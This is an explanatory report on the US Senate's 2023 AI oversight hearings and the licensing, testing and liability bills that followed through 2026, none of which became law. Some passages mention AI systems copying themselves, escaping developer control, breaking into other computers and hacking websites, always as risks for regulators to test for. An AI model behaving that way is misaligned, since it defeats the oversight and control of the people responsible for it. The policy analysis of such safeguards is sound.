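# The Senate's 2023 "Oversight of A.I." hearings and the federal AI law that did not follow

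## The two hearings and what it takes to turn a hearing into law

On May 16 and July 25, 2023, a US Senate subcommittee held two hearings on how the federal government should regulate artificial intelligence (AI). Their titles were "Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence" and "Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation." Six witnesses from AI companies and universities testified, and senators of both parties spoke in favor of a federal agency to license powerful AI models, safety tests before release, and a right to sue AI companies. By December 2026, Congress had passed no general AI law, meaning a federal statute that sets binding safety, licensing or liability rules for advanced AI models rather than covering a single use such as deepfakes.

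The Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law is part of the Senate Judiciary Committee. In 2023 its chair was Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, and its ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) was Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri. Both had been state attorneys general, and both repeatedly raised the question of who would enforce any new rules.

### The May hearing

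OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. On March 22 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop quickly. It also asked for dedicated regulators, audits and liability for harm caused by AI. The letter eventually drew 31,810 signatures. The Decoder, a technology news site, listed Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus among the signers, and all three were later among the six witnesses at the hearings.

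Eight weeks after the letter, Blumenthal opened the May hearing with a recording of a voice like his own warning of what happens when technology outpaces regulation. He then explained that voice-cloning software trained on his floor speeches had produced the audio, and that ChatGPT had written the words when asked how he would open the hearing. He said he kept thinking that the same tools could have produced an endorsement of Ukraine's surrender or of Vladimir Putin's leadership.

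Blumenthal told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the subcommittee wanted him there because he had drawn attention to the pitfalls of AI as well as its promise. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, chaired the company's AI ethics board and sat on the national committee that advises the president on AI. She disagreed with Altman about regulation. IBM, an older company that sells to businesses, wanted rules for particular uses of AI and no new agency. Blumenthal introduced Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, as well known for his challenges to contemporary AI.

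The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists 13 senators as present. Nine sat on the 11-seat subcommittee, and the other four came from the full committee, including its chair, Richard Durbin of Illinois, and its senior Republican, Lindsey Graham of South Carolina. All 13 spoke, nine Democrats and four Republicans. Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them." The next day a Brookings commentary, *Senate hearing highlights AI harms and need for tougher regulation* (2023), listed the often bipartisan calls for tougher rules among the hearing's surprises.

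The senators did not want a pause, though. When Hawley raised the open letter, Marcus said he took it "spiritually, not literally," and would rather hold back mass deployment until companies could show that their systems were safe. Altman said OpenAI was not then training GPT-5, but he favored safety standards over a pause of a fixed number of months. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, pointed out that no body existed to enforce a pause, and Blumenthal warned that the country's adversaries would not wait. The letter's other requests, for regulators, audits and liability, were much closer to the agenda that Blumenthal and Hawley were setting out.

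### The White House pledges and the July hearing

On July 21, four days before the second hearing, President Biden announced that seven companies had made voluntary commitments on AI: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House fact sheet, which an archive of AI policy documents reproduces in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), sets out eight promises. The companies would:

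- test their systems for security risks before release, partly through independent experts;
- share information on managing risks with one another and with governments;
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
- make it easier for outsiders to find and report flaws;
- develop watermarks or other ways to mark AI-generated content;
- report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do;
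- research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
- apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

The administration presented the pledges as a stopgap. It promised an executive order and said it would pursue bipartisan legislation. The pledge document, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies*, includes the admission that AI "will require new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement." When eight more companies joined in September, the White House called the pledges a bridge to government action in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Associated Press reporters O'Brien and Miller (2023), in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements*, noted on the first day that nobody had specified who would audit the companies or hold them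 to account.

Blumenthal made the same complaint at the July hearing. He praised the commitments as "profoundly significant" and took them as proof that testing and transparency would not stifle innovation, but he also called them "unspecific and unenforceable." Later in the session he gave an example of how a vague promise to test lets companies do very different work and still say they have tested. Anthropic had spent months with leading biosecurity experts checking whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, while another company, he understood, had used graduate students for the same job.

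Later evidence mostly supports him. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024, using what each had published by the end of that year. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On the protection of model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The scores measure disclosure, so a company that kept a promise without publishing evidence of it would get no credit, and security is the area where companies can most easily justify not publishing. This uncertainty exists because the White House set up no way to monitor compliance. The July 2023 pledges were also narrower than they sounded. Wang and colleagues note that they covered only models more powerful than any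 then on the market, which excluded GPT-4. The companies said they would keep to the pledges until regulations covering the same issues came into force, but Congress has passed no such rules for them.

For the July hearing, Blumenthal wanted to move from general principles to "real laws, enforceable laws," and he chose witnesses with technical authority. Dario Amodei was chief executive of Anthropic, which Blumenthal described as a leading company founded to build AI that is "helpful, honest, and harmless." Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, had done some of the basic research behind modern AI and was widely known as one of its "godfathers." Russell was a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, whose work Blumenthal credited with shaping the European Union's AI Act. These witnesses talked more about future risks, whereas by Altman's account most of the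 May hearing had been about current ones. Amodei warned that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks, and Bengio said that human-level AI could be anywhere from a few years to a few decades away.

The July transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation* (2024), lists five senators as present, down from 13 at the earlier hearing: Blumenthal, Hawley, Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, Jon Ossoff of Georgia and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. The drop does not necessarily reflect fading interest, since the session began in mid-afternoon on a day when many senators were flying back to Washington. Blumenthal himself had landed less than an hour before. Still, the "bipartisan unanimity" he described in closing covered only a very small group.

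### Social media and Section 230

Senators at both hearings compared AI with social media. In May, Blumenthal said Congress had "failed to meet the moment" on social media and now had the same choice with AI. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, said Congress must not be as late in dealing with generative AI. In July, Hawley said many of the companies were the same, naming Google, Microsoft and Meta, and Blackburn said nobody had intended social media to harm children either.

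Altman resisted the comparison, saying "this is not social media." A person uses ChatGPT alone, he said, to produce text that can then be checked or changed, and the text spreads only if someone posts it elsewhere. He had a point about how harm spreads, and therefore about which rules would fit, but it hardly addressed the senators' main argument that Congress had held back while an industry was young and then found it too entrenched to regulate.

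Their main example was Section 230, a provision of a 1996 law that shields online services from most lawsuits over content supplied by others. Graham compared these services to a company that owns a billboard. Someone slandered on the billboard can sue the speaker, but Congress decided that they should not be able to sue the company, because it wanted the internet to grow. Graham then described a mother who tells a company three times that bullies are using its app against her child. The app's terms of use promise to prevent bullying, but she gets no reply. The child dies by suicide, and she cannot sue. Graham asked the witnesses whether they agreed that this should not happen again, and they did.

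It is less clear whether Section 230 covers a chatbot, because a chatbot composes its answers. Marcus distinguished between reproducing content and generating it, but he said nobody knew for certain how the law applied. Altman told Graham that OpenAI was not claiming Section 230 protection.

Removing a legal shield does not by itself give anyone grounds to sue, so Hawley wanted a private right of action, a provision in a statute that lets harmed individuals sue instead of leaving enforcement to officials. Altman, puzzled, asked, "Can't people sue us?" People can sue under older and more general laws, many of them state laws. Hawley's point was that no federal statute guaranteed people harmed by generative AI the right to take their case to court.

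Online privacy was the senators' other example of federal failure. Blackburn complained that Congress had never set a single national privacy standard that would take precedence over the states' rules. Overriding state laws with federal law is called preemption. Congress can set a minimum and let states go further, forbid states to add anything, or block state laws without putting much in their place. Companies usually prefer one set of rules to fifty, so lawmakers can offer preemption in exchange for stricter federal requirements.

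### What the senators thought of Congress

Several senators doubted Congress's ability to regulate AI. Durbin said in May that Congress was not designed to deal with rapid change and that the Senate in particular was created for "just the opposite: slow things down." Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat who had served in both chambers, had concluded that Congress could not keep up with the speed of technology. Graham wanted an agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress, which should be easy to create." John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses to suppose that many members did not understand AI and might rush in and regulate it badly anyway.

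Durbin and Welch blamed the structure of Congress, while Hawley blamed the leaders of both parties. In July he said the real question was "will Congress actually do anything?" During his time in the Senate, he said, he had heard a lot of talk about large technology companies but seen "zero movement" toward a full Senate vote on meaningful legislation. Klobuchar agreed that it was time to act and warned that unless Congress moved quickly, "we could decay into not just partisanship but inaction."

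The usual proposal was to give the problem to a body that could act faster than Congress, such as a new agency or, in Hawley's case, the courts. But only Congress can create a federal agency or a federal right to sue, so either approach still required Congress to pass a law.

### From a hearing to a statute

A hearing binds nobody. The witnesses testify under oath, but the senators do not vote, and nothing they say obliges them to write a bill or support one. A senator's "commitment" from 2023 is therefore a stated position. To become law, a proposal has to get through these steps:

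1. **Committee.** A senator introduces a bill, and the Senate sends it to a committee. The committee can amend the text and vote to send it on to the full Senate, or it can do nothing, which is how most bills end. For AI even the choice of committee is awkward: Blackburn noted that Judiciary and Commerce would both have a say.
2. **Floor time.** The majority leader largely decides which bills the full Senate takes up. In 2023 that was Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, who was promising an AI bill of his own.
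3. **Sixty votes.** A bill needs only a simple majority to pass, but Senate rules let opponents prolong debate indefinitely unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. Certain budget bills escape this rule, though the Senate keeps most regulation out of them.
4. **Unanimous consent.** The Senate can skip all this and pass a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. A single objection sends the sponsors back to waiting for floor time.
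5. **The House.** The House of Representatives must pass exactly the same text. If it changes anything, the Senate has to agree to the change.
6. **The president.** The president signs the bill or vetoes it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

Sponsors can also attach their proposal to a bill that Congress feels obliged to pass, such as the annual defense bill, but then they need the consent of that bill's negotiators.

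The hearings had a bipartisan mood, but few Republicans attended compared with the number a contested AI bill needed in the Senate. In 2023 Democrats and the independents who sided with them held 51 seats, so such a bill needed at least nine Republican votes to reach 60. Four Republicans came to the May hearing and two to the July one. A bill also had to pass the House, which Republicans controlled.

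A bill also expires if it has not become law by the end of the two-year Congress in which it was introduced, and its sponsors must then reintroduce it and start over. Bills from the year of the hearings expired in January 2025, and those pending in December 2026 have about a month left. Blumenthal and Blackburn brought up the Kids Online Safety Act at the hearings as their attempt to repair the failure on social media. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, but it expired because the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

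## Licensing and testing by a federal agency: the case made in 2023 and what became of it

Senators and witnesses in 2023 repeatedly discussed two ways of controlling AI developers. Under licensing, a developer needs the government's permission to build or release certain models, and the government can withdraw that permission. Under testing, the developer, outside auditors or the government must check a model for dangerous abilities, usually before release, but nobody necessarily has the power to stop the release. Hawley and Blumenthal endorsed both in September 2023, but the bill they introduced two years later required testing and not licensing.

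### The case for licensing in May 2023

Graham used nuclear power as his model at the May hearing, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. Nobody can just decide to build a nuclear plant, he said, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses plants and governs how companies build them. He knew of three time-tested ways to protect consumers from a product: statutes, lawsuits and agencies. He said AI had no statute of its own and people could not sue social media companies, so he wanted an agency that "issues them a license and can take it away." He argued that companies would have a strong reason to be careful if they could lose their business. Altman agreed that an agency should clearly have the power to issue and revoke licenses.

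Altman gave a fuller plan when Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms they would make as "queen or king for a day." He would create an agency to license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and to revoke the license of a company that broke safety standards. Those standards would require a model to pass tests for dangerous abilities before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape its developer's control. Independent experts, not just the company or the agency, would audit whether the model complied.

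Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, could not picture a licensing scheme for so vast a field. Altman narrowed his proposal considerably in reply, telling her he wanted licenses for more powerful systems on the way to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across the full range of abilities), not for what models could do at the time. His license would therefore have covered nothing that OpenAI was then selling. Graham had asked him about "these tools you're creating," so the two men agreed on less than their exchange suggested.

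Any licensing law would also have to define the models it covered. When Ossoff asked for a definition, Altman offered two. The easier was to require a license for any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. He preferred to require one for models with certain abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or behavior, or helping to create new biological agents. A developer can estimate computing power before training starts, but Altman said the threshold would have to change, and might have to come down as algorithms became more efficient. Dangerous abilities are closer to what the senators feared, but often nobody can tell whether a model has them until it has been built and tested.

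Marcus took as his model the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medicines before companies can sell them. A developer planning to release a product to 100 million people would have to make a "safety case" explaining why the benefits outweighed the harms, and qualified outside scientists would review it. The agency would monitor products after release and could recall them. His example was Auto-GPT, a program that let AI systems use the internet and work with source code. Outside programmers had built it within weeks of OpenAI releasing plugins for ChatGPT, and Marcus wanted somebody to check such a product for cybersecurity dangers before its release. The example also supports his case for monitoring after release, since reviewers looking at ChatGPT alone might not have anticipated what other people would build with it.

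Welch wanted an independent commission. He said Congress had created one when railroads were trampling on the interests of farmers and another when Wall Street had no rules, and he thought AI and social media had reached the same point. The law firm Pillsbury named Durbin, Welch, Booker and Graham, the only Republican of the four, among the senators who supported an AI agency at the hearing.

### Objections to an agency

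IBM's alternative, which Montgomery called "precision regulation," would apply the strictest rules to the riskiest uses of AI. People would have a right to know when they were dealing with an AI system. Companies using AI for high-risk purposes would have to assess its effects, including bias, and show the results. Existing regulators would enforce these rules, and Montgomery did not want to slow their work on present harms. She pointed out that a company is already responsible for discrimination in its lending or hiring, whether it relied on software or a person.

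Coons replied that existing regulators were short of resources and lacked many of the legal powers they needed, and Montgomery agreed. Hirono raised a more basic objection. Someone can ask the same AI tool for a joke or for material to commit election fraud, so she asked how a regulator would sort the tool by its use. IBM's approach suits software that a bank buys to assess loans, but it is less suited to a general chatbot because the developer does not know in advance what users will ask for. The law can still punish election fraud afterward. Under questioning, Montgomery made some concessions, telling Graham that some AI tools might need a license and Booker that she could imagine the need for a specialized monitoring agency.

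Supporters of an agency also had concerns about it. Marcus warned of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator. He said the rules might look serious but change nothing, while imposing costs that only the largest companies could bear. Altman, who ran OpenAI, said the pressure should fall on his company, Google and the few other leaders, and that lawmakers should leave room for startups, independent researchers and open-source developers, who publish their work for others to use and modify. A high threshold for licensing would spare small companies most of the cost, but it would do little to stop the leading companies from influencing the agency.

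By the end of the May hearing, Graham and several Democrats had endorsed an agency, but the subcommittee's leaders, Blumenthal and Hawley, had not. Hawley said an agency might work, but that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate." He preferred to let people sue. Blumenthal told the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies would still "run circles around them" unless the agencies had money and scientific expertise. He also said one could think of five failures for every success in government regulation.

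### Tests, licenses and recalls in July

"I've come to the conclusion that we need some kind of regulatory agency," Blumenthal said in his opening statement on July 25, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. He saw a bipartisan consensus forming on several ideas, including licenses for companies doing high-risk AI development. He also wanted independent testing and auditing, preferably by the new agency, which would both write rules and fund research into countermeasures.

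Testing mattered most to Amodei. He said that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks, which helps keep the public safe. Anthropic's six-month study had found that AI models could already supply some of those steps, though incompletely and unreliably. He warned of a risk that, if progress continued, they would supply the rest within two to three years. He wanted every new model to pass a set of safety tests before release, including some run by outside groups and by the government's national security experts.

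His forecast was fairly close on timing. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that several developers had taken similar precautions. But failing to rule out a danger is weaker evidence than showing that a model can supply every missing step.

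Amodei acknowledged that testing was poorly understood. He said companies could not easily find all of a model's bad behaviors without first releasing it widely, and wide release was what created the risk. He warned that unless the government paid for better measurement, the regulatory apparatus would be "a rubber stamp." He compared the state of testing to the first years of flight, when nobody knew what made planes crash, and wanted a process that could incorporate new lessons. He did not mind whether a new or existing agency ran it, as long as it was working by 2025 or 2026.

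Russell's testimony shows how far AI was from fitting Graham's nuclear model. He recalled that regulators first asked reactor designers to show that a major core accident would happen no more than once in 10,000 years, then once in a million, and later once in 10 million. Designers could meet those standards because they understood their materials and designs. Russell said the comparable understanding of AI was in its infancy.

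Bengio wanted licenses for people and organizations, with standard duties to evaluate their systems and reduce possible harm. License holders would have to allow independent audits, and the government would restrict systems whose risks were unacceptable. He argued that an agency was needed because Congress could not write every necessary protection into a statute when nobody knew what the rules should be in one, two or three years. He also said the United States needed an agency to give it a single voice when coordinating with other countries.

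Russell supported licensing, outside testing and a national agency, and also proposed two rules about what AI systems do. The first would require developers to build in a kill switch and use it if a system broke into other computers or copied itself. The second would require them to take a system off the market if it did certain prohibited things, from defaming real people to helping terrorists build biological weapons, until they could show that it would never do the same thing again.

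Russell's reasons for the recall rule were partly financial. He had seen estimates that about $10 billion a month was going into startups pursuing artificial general intelligence, and he did not think any government agency could match that spending. He reasoned that a company that might go out of business after a recall would spend its own money on understanding its systems.

Amodei supported recalls too, because he expected some unsafe models to pass the tests by mistake. But he said a company can change a model or cut off a user only while it runs the model on its own servers. Once it has released the model for anyone to download, the matter is "entirely out of your hands." Russell's rule could therefore work against ChatGPT or Claude but would come too late for models that people had already copied. Blumenthal, who had dealt with recalls as a state attorney general, added that consumers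 often ignored them and that the rule would need "a cop on the AI beat."

### The September framework and the commission bills

By September 12, 2023, when the subcommittee met again, Hawley and Blumenthal had published a joint framework for legislation. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript of that hearing, Blumenthal said the framework would require licenses for companies doing high-risk AI development and have an independent oversight body with AI expertise administer and enforce the law. It also included transparency rules, national security protections and legal liability for AI companies. Hawley had endorsed a licensing body four months after doubting that an agency would work. The liability provisions may have made this easier for him, since Blumenthal had argued in July that private lawsuits were a good check on captured agencies.

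Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the subcommittee that licensing was "indispensable in certain high-risk scenarios," though not sufficient. He compared it to a driver's license. He also wanted existing agencies to learn to assess AI in their own fields, with the FDA, for example, still approving drugs. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker NVIDIA, accepted that some high-risk services might need licenses. But he said that no nation controlled a chokepoint in AI development and that safety rules would fail without international cooperation.

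Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, said that audits, assessments and certifications were necessary but were "half measures," and that companies turned them into box-checking exercises. He wanted lawmakers to ask whether some systems should exist at all, and to ban practices such as emotion recognition and predictive policing. His criticism applies to any testing regime that leaves a company free to release whatever it has tested.

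Blumenthal hoped for legislation by the end of the year, but he and Hawley had not turned their licensing plan into a bill by then. Other senators did introduce bills for new agencies. Welch and Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, reintroduced their Digital Platform Commission Act on May 18, two days after the first hearing. It would have created an independent regulator for the technology industry, whose goals included competition and consumer protection. Graham and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act on July 27, two days after the second hearing. Their commission would have licensed the largest online platforms. Both bills were mainly about platforms and would not have set up a system for licensing advanced AI models. Both expired in January 2025 without a vote in the full Senate.

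### The 2025 bill: mandatory tests without a license

On September 29, 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Altman had called this kind of threshold the easiest, though he thought another kind would be more accurate.

Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Department of Energy would have to set up a program to test these models for dangerous behavior. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over materials that could include their code, training data and model weights, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2938 (119th) Bill Overview*. A developer that failed to comply would be barred from releasing its model and fined at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. The program would end after seven years unless Congress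 renewed it.

Altman's licensing plan would keep a model that failed its tests off the market, while S. 2938 would let a developer that had cooperated release its model whatever the results. Each year the department would give Congress detailed recommendations for federal oversight, and Congress would then decide whether to pass another law.

*S 2938 Introduced* (2025), a post on the blog Chemical Facility Security News, agrees that the bill gives the Energy Department no formal power to regulate developers, but argues that compulsory disclosure backed by a penalty amounts to regulation in practice and is certain to grow into more. The prediction is speculative, but the argument about disclosure has some force, because a developer would have to satisfy the department's requests before it could release anything. The post also points out that the bill provides no new funding. Blumenthal had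 warned in May 2023 about agencies without resources, yet his own bill would have given the department a highly technical job.

S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced and stayed there. A year later, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote, arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had just publicly voiced fears about their companies' products, and AI agents had recently hacked into public websites. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, had already signaled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ran past the November elections. On September 16, Everett and Gold (2026) described the window for action before the elections as "essentially shut"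 in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*.

The senators did not get their vote, and other attempts that month also failed. Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026: *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), but it did not become law. A Republican objection stopped a separate AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat (Belmore, 2026: *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection blocks it*). Hawley called for new AI regulations again at a hearing on September 30, a position that put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

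### What the executive branch did without a statute

By then the Trump administration was exercising some of the power that Graham had wanted to give an agency. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. A Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), concludes that these actions amount to licensing in practice.

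The label fits in one important respect, because the government showed that it could take a model off the market. S. 2938 would not have let the Energy Department do that merely because a model had failed its tests. But Altman had also proposed defined safety standards and independent audits, and Marcus had wanted outside scientists to review each developer's safety case. The Information reported in early November 2026 that officials would not disclose information about the framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). That secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the government is applying the same standard to every company.

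## Letting people sue AI companies: the case made in 2023 and what became of it

Near the end of the May 2023 hearing, Hawley suggested an alternative to an agency, asking the witnesses, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" An industry that could capture a single agency would find it much harder to control thousands of separate plaintiffs, judges and juries. Over the next three and a half years, Hawley sponsored or cosponsored four main bills that would have exposed AI companies to more lawsuits or to criminal charges, each with Democratic partners. None had become law by December 2026.

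### The case for lawsuits, and the replies

Hawley wanted a broad federal private right of action, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. People who said generative AI had harmed them, for instance by giving them false medical or election information, could sue individually or through class actions, which decide many people's claims in one case. Congress would define the wrong and the remedies in a statute.

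Blumenthal had said in his opening statement that making companies answer for their business decisions could be "the most powerful tool of all." Suppose, for example, that a flaw in a chatbot will injure 1,000 users, each of whom could win $200,000 in court, and that fixing it would cost $20 million. A company that expects to pay all $200 million will fix the flaw before release. If only one victim in 20 sues and wins, the company expects to pay $10 million, so leaving the flaw alone is cheaper. A right to sue therefore changes a company's conduct only if enough people can afford to use it, which is why it matters whether they can bring class actions and recover lawyers' fees. The threat of lawsuits is also weaker for a catastrophe such as a biological attack, because a company cannot pay more than it owns.

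Altman thought people could already sue under other laws, but he said clearer laws about this technology would "definitely" be a good thing. Marcus was more doubtful about relying on lawsuits. He said Hawley's plan would "make a lot of lawyers wealthy" and that litigation can take a decade or more. Hawley asked whether he really thought it would be slower than Congress, and Marcus said that in some ways it would. Marcus also thought lawsuits would leave gaps, because the law was built to deal with individual false statements and someone might use AI to produce billions of pieces of misinformation. Still, he did not want to rule out litigation. Klobuchar had said earlier that asking small newspapers "to go out and sue all the time" could not be the answer to AI companies using their work.

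Montgomery said IBM had long favored tying liability to reasonable care. This is close to a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. A company that had taken those steps would not have to pay, even if someone got hurt. Blumenthal told her that such a duty was compatible with Hawley's idea, since the statute could create the duty and let individuals enforce it.

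### Whether Section 230 protects a chatbot

Altman told Graham that he did not think Section 230 was "even the right framework" for AI. When Graham asked whether someone harmed by OpenAI's tool could sue the company under existing law, Altman first said the question was beyond his legal expertise. He had told Durbin that responsibility should be shared by companies like his, those who build products on OpenAI's models, and users. But his testimony did not stop OpenAI from raising Section 230 in a later case, and it did not bind the company's competitors.

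The legal question is whether the developer supplied the words. Under Section 230, anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing information is a provider of it. A chatbot's developer seems to fit this definition because its model, rather than an outside person, wrote the text. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested as much during a Supreme Court argument in February 2023, though his remark was not a ruling. A developer could reply that the user asked for the text and that the facts in it came from other people's web pages. That defense is fairly good when a chatbot quotes a page accurately, but poor when it makes something up. Axios reported in *Bipartisan bill denies Section 230 protection for AI* (2023) that legal experts and lawmakers had questioned whether AI-created works would qualify for immunity.

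### A user harmed by false medical advice

Blumenthal complained at the May hearing that chatbots would answer questions about drug interactions. A woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, might ask a chatbot whether she can also take ibuprofen for back pain. The two drugs together raise the risk of serious bleeding, so if the chatbot tells her the combination is safe and she takes both, she could end up in the hospital.

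She could sue for negligence under ordinary state law. She would have to show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused her injury. The conversation log would help her show causation, but the company could argue that she had ignored the label on the bottle or a warning from her pharmacist. The duty might be harder to establish. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected a suit by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a published guide to wild mushrooms. The court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's facts.

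She could instead bring a product liability claim, arguing that the chatbot was defective. The mushroom case is an obstacle to this too, because the court held that product liability law covers a book as a physical object but not the ideas in it. She would need to persuade a judge that the chatbot is a product and that its design, not merely false information, caused her injury.

Courts have begun to consider these arguments, with mixed results. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following months of conversations with one of its chatbots. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of her case proceed. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed. She also declined, at that early stage, to hold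 that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. The company had not based its motion on Section 230, so the ruling did not decide whether that law applied. Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026, before the case reached a jury.

OpenAI won a defamation case in Georgia the same month as Conway's ruling. The radio host Mark Walters had sued after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. The state court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong and the journalist had not believed the claim. The woman in the example believed what she read and was injured as a result, so her case would be stronger, but the company would probably point to a similar warning.

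### The Section 230 bill and the blocked vote

In May 2023, Hawley told Marcus it would be "easy" for Congress to exclude generative AI from Section 230. On June 14, he and Blumenthal introduced S. 1993, the *No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act*. According to Tech Policy Press, the bill would have removed Section 230 immunity when the conduct behind a claim involved the "use or provision" of generative AI. Hawley's office gave deepfakes, lifelike false images of real people, as an example of the harm the senators had in mind (*Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers*, 2023).

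For the woman on warfarin, the bill would only have taken away one defense the company might have used. She would still have had to prove negligence or a defect under state law. In May, Hawley had proposed a new right to sue, but this bill did not create one.

The Senate sent S. 1993 to the Commerce Committee, and ProPublica's *S.1993* lists no committee action after that. On December 13 Hawley tried to bypass the committee by asking the full Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent. *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023), published by the law firm Akin Gump two days earlier, describes a letter against the bill from an unusually broad coalition that included the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the technology industry group Chamber of Progress and the conservative group Americans for Prosperity. The coalition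 wrote that the bill would threaten free expression, content moderation and innovation. The bill's wording gives this worry some basis, because many search engines and social networks now build generative AI into their services, and a company that fears lawsuits over a feature may restrict lawful speech along with harmful speech.

Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked the bill by objecting to it, the Washington Examiner reported in *Hawley's attempt to revoke Section 230 protections for AI blocked by Cruz* (2023). Cruz was the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, where the bill had been waiting for six months. He was an unlikely defender of Section 230, having attacked it himself. Techdirt's *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill*, a commentary hostile to the bill, called most of his reasoning misleading but said he made a few good points. Hawley told the Senate that the government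 was protecting large technology companies, according to his office's *Hawley's Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (2023).

The episode does not show how many senators opposed the bill, because they never voted on it. It expired in January 2025.

### The AI LEAD Act

Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a narrower right to sue in July 2025. Their AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act would have let people sue companies for using their personal data or creative works without consent. In a statement published by Hawley's office, Blumenthal said people needed legal tools of their own, "not relying on government enforcement alone." The bill dealt with how companies gather data and would not have helped someone injured by a chatbot's answer.

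On September 29, 2025, Durbin and Hawley introduced a bill much closer to what Hawley had described in 2023. Two weeks earlier Garcia and other parents had testified at a hearing that Hawley chaired on harm from chatbots. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, numbered S. 2937, would classify AI systems as products and let individuals, groups of individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue in federal court. A person could win by proving, as more likely than not, any one of four things:

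- The developer did not take reasonable care in designing the system, and this caused the harm.
- The developer did not take reasonable care to provide adequate instructions or warnings, and this caused the harm.
- The developer made a specific promise about the system that turned out to be false, and this caused the harm.
- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when people used or misused it in a foreseeable way, and the defect caused the harm.

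The last of these is strict liability, under which the developer has to pay even if it took every possible precaution. It goes further than the reasonable-care standard Montgomery supported.

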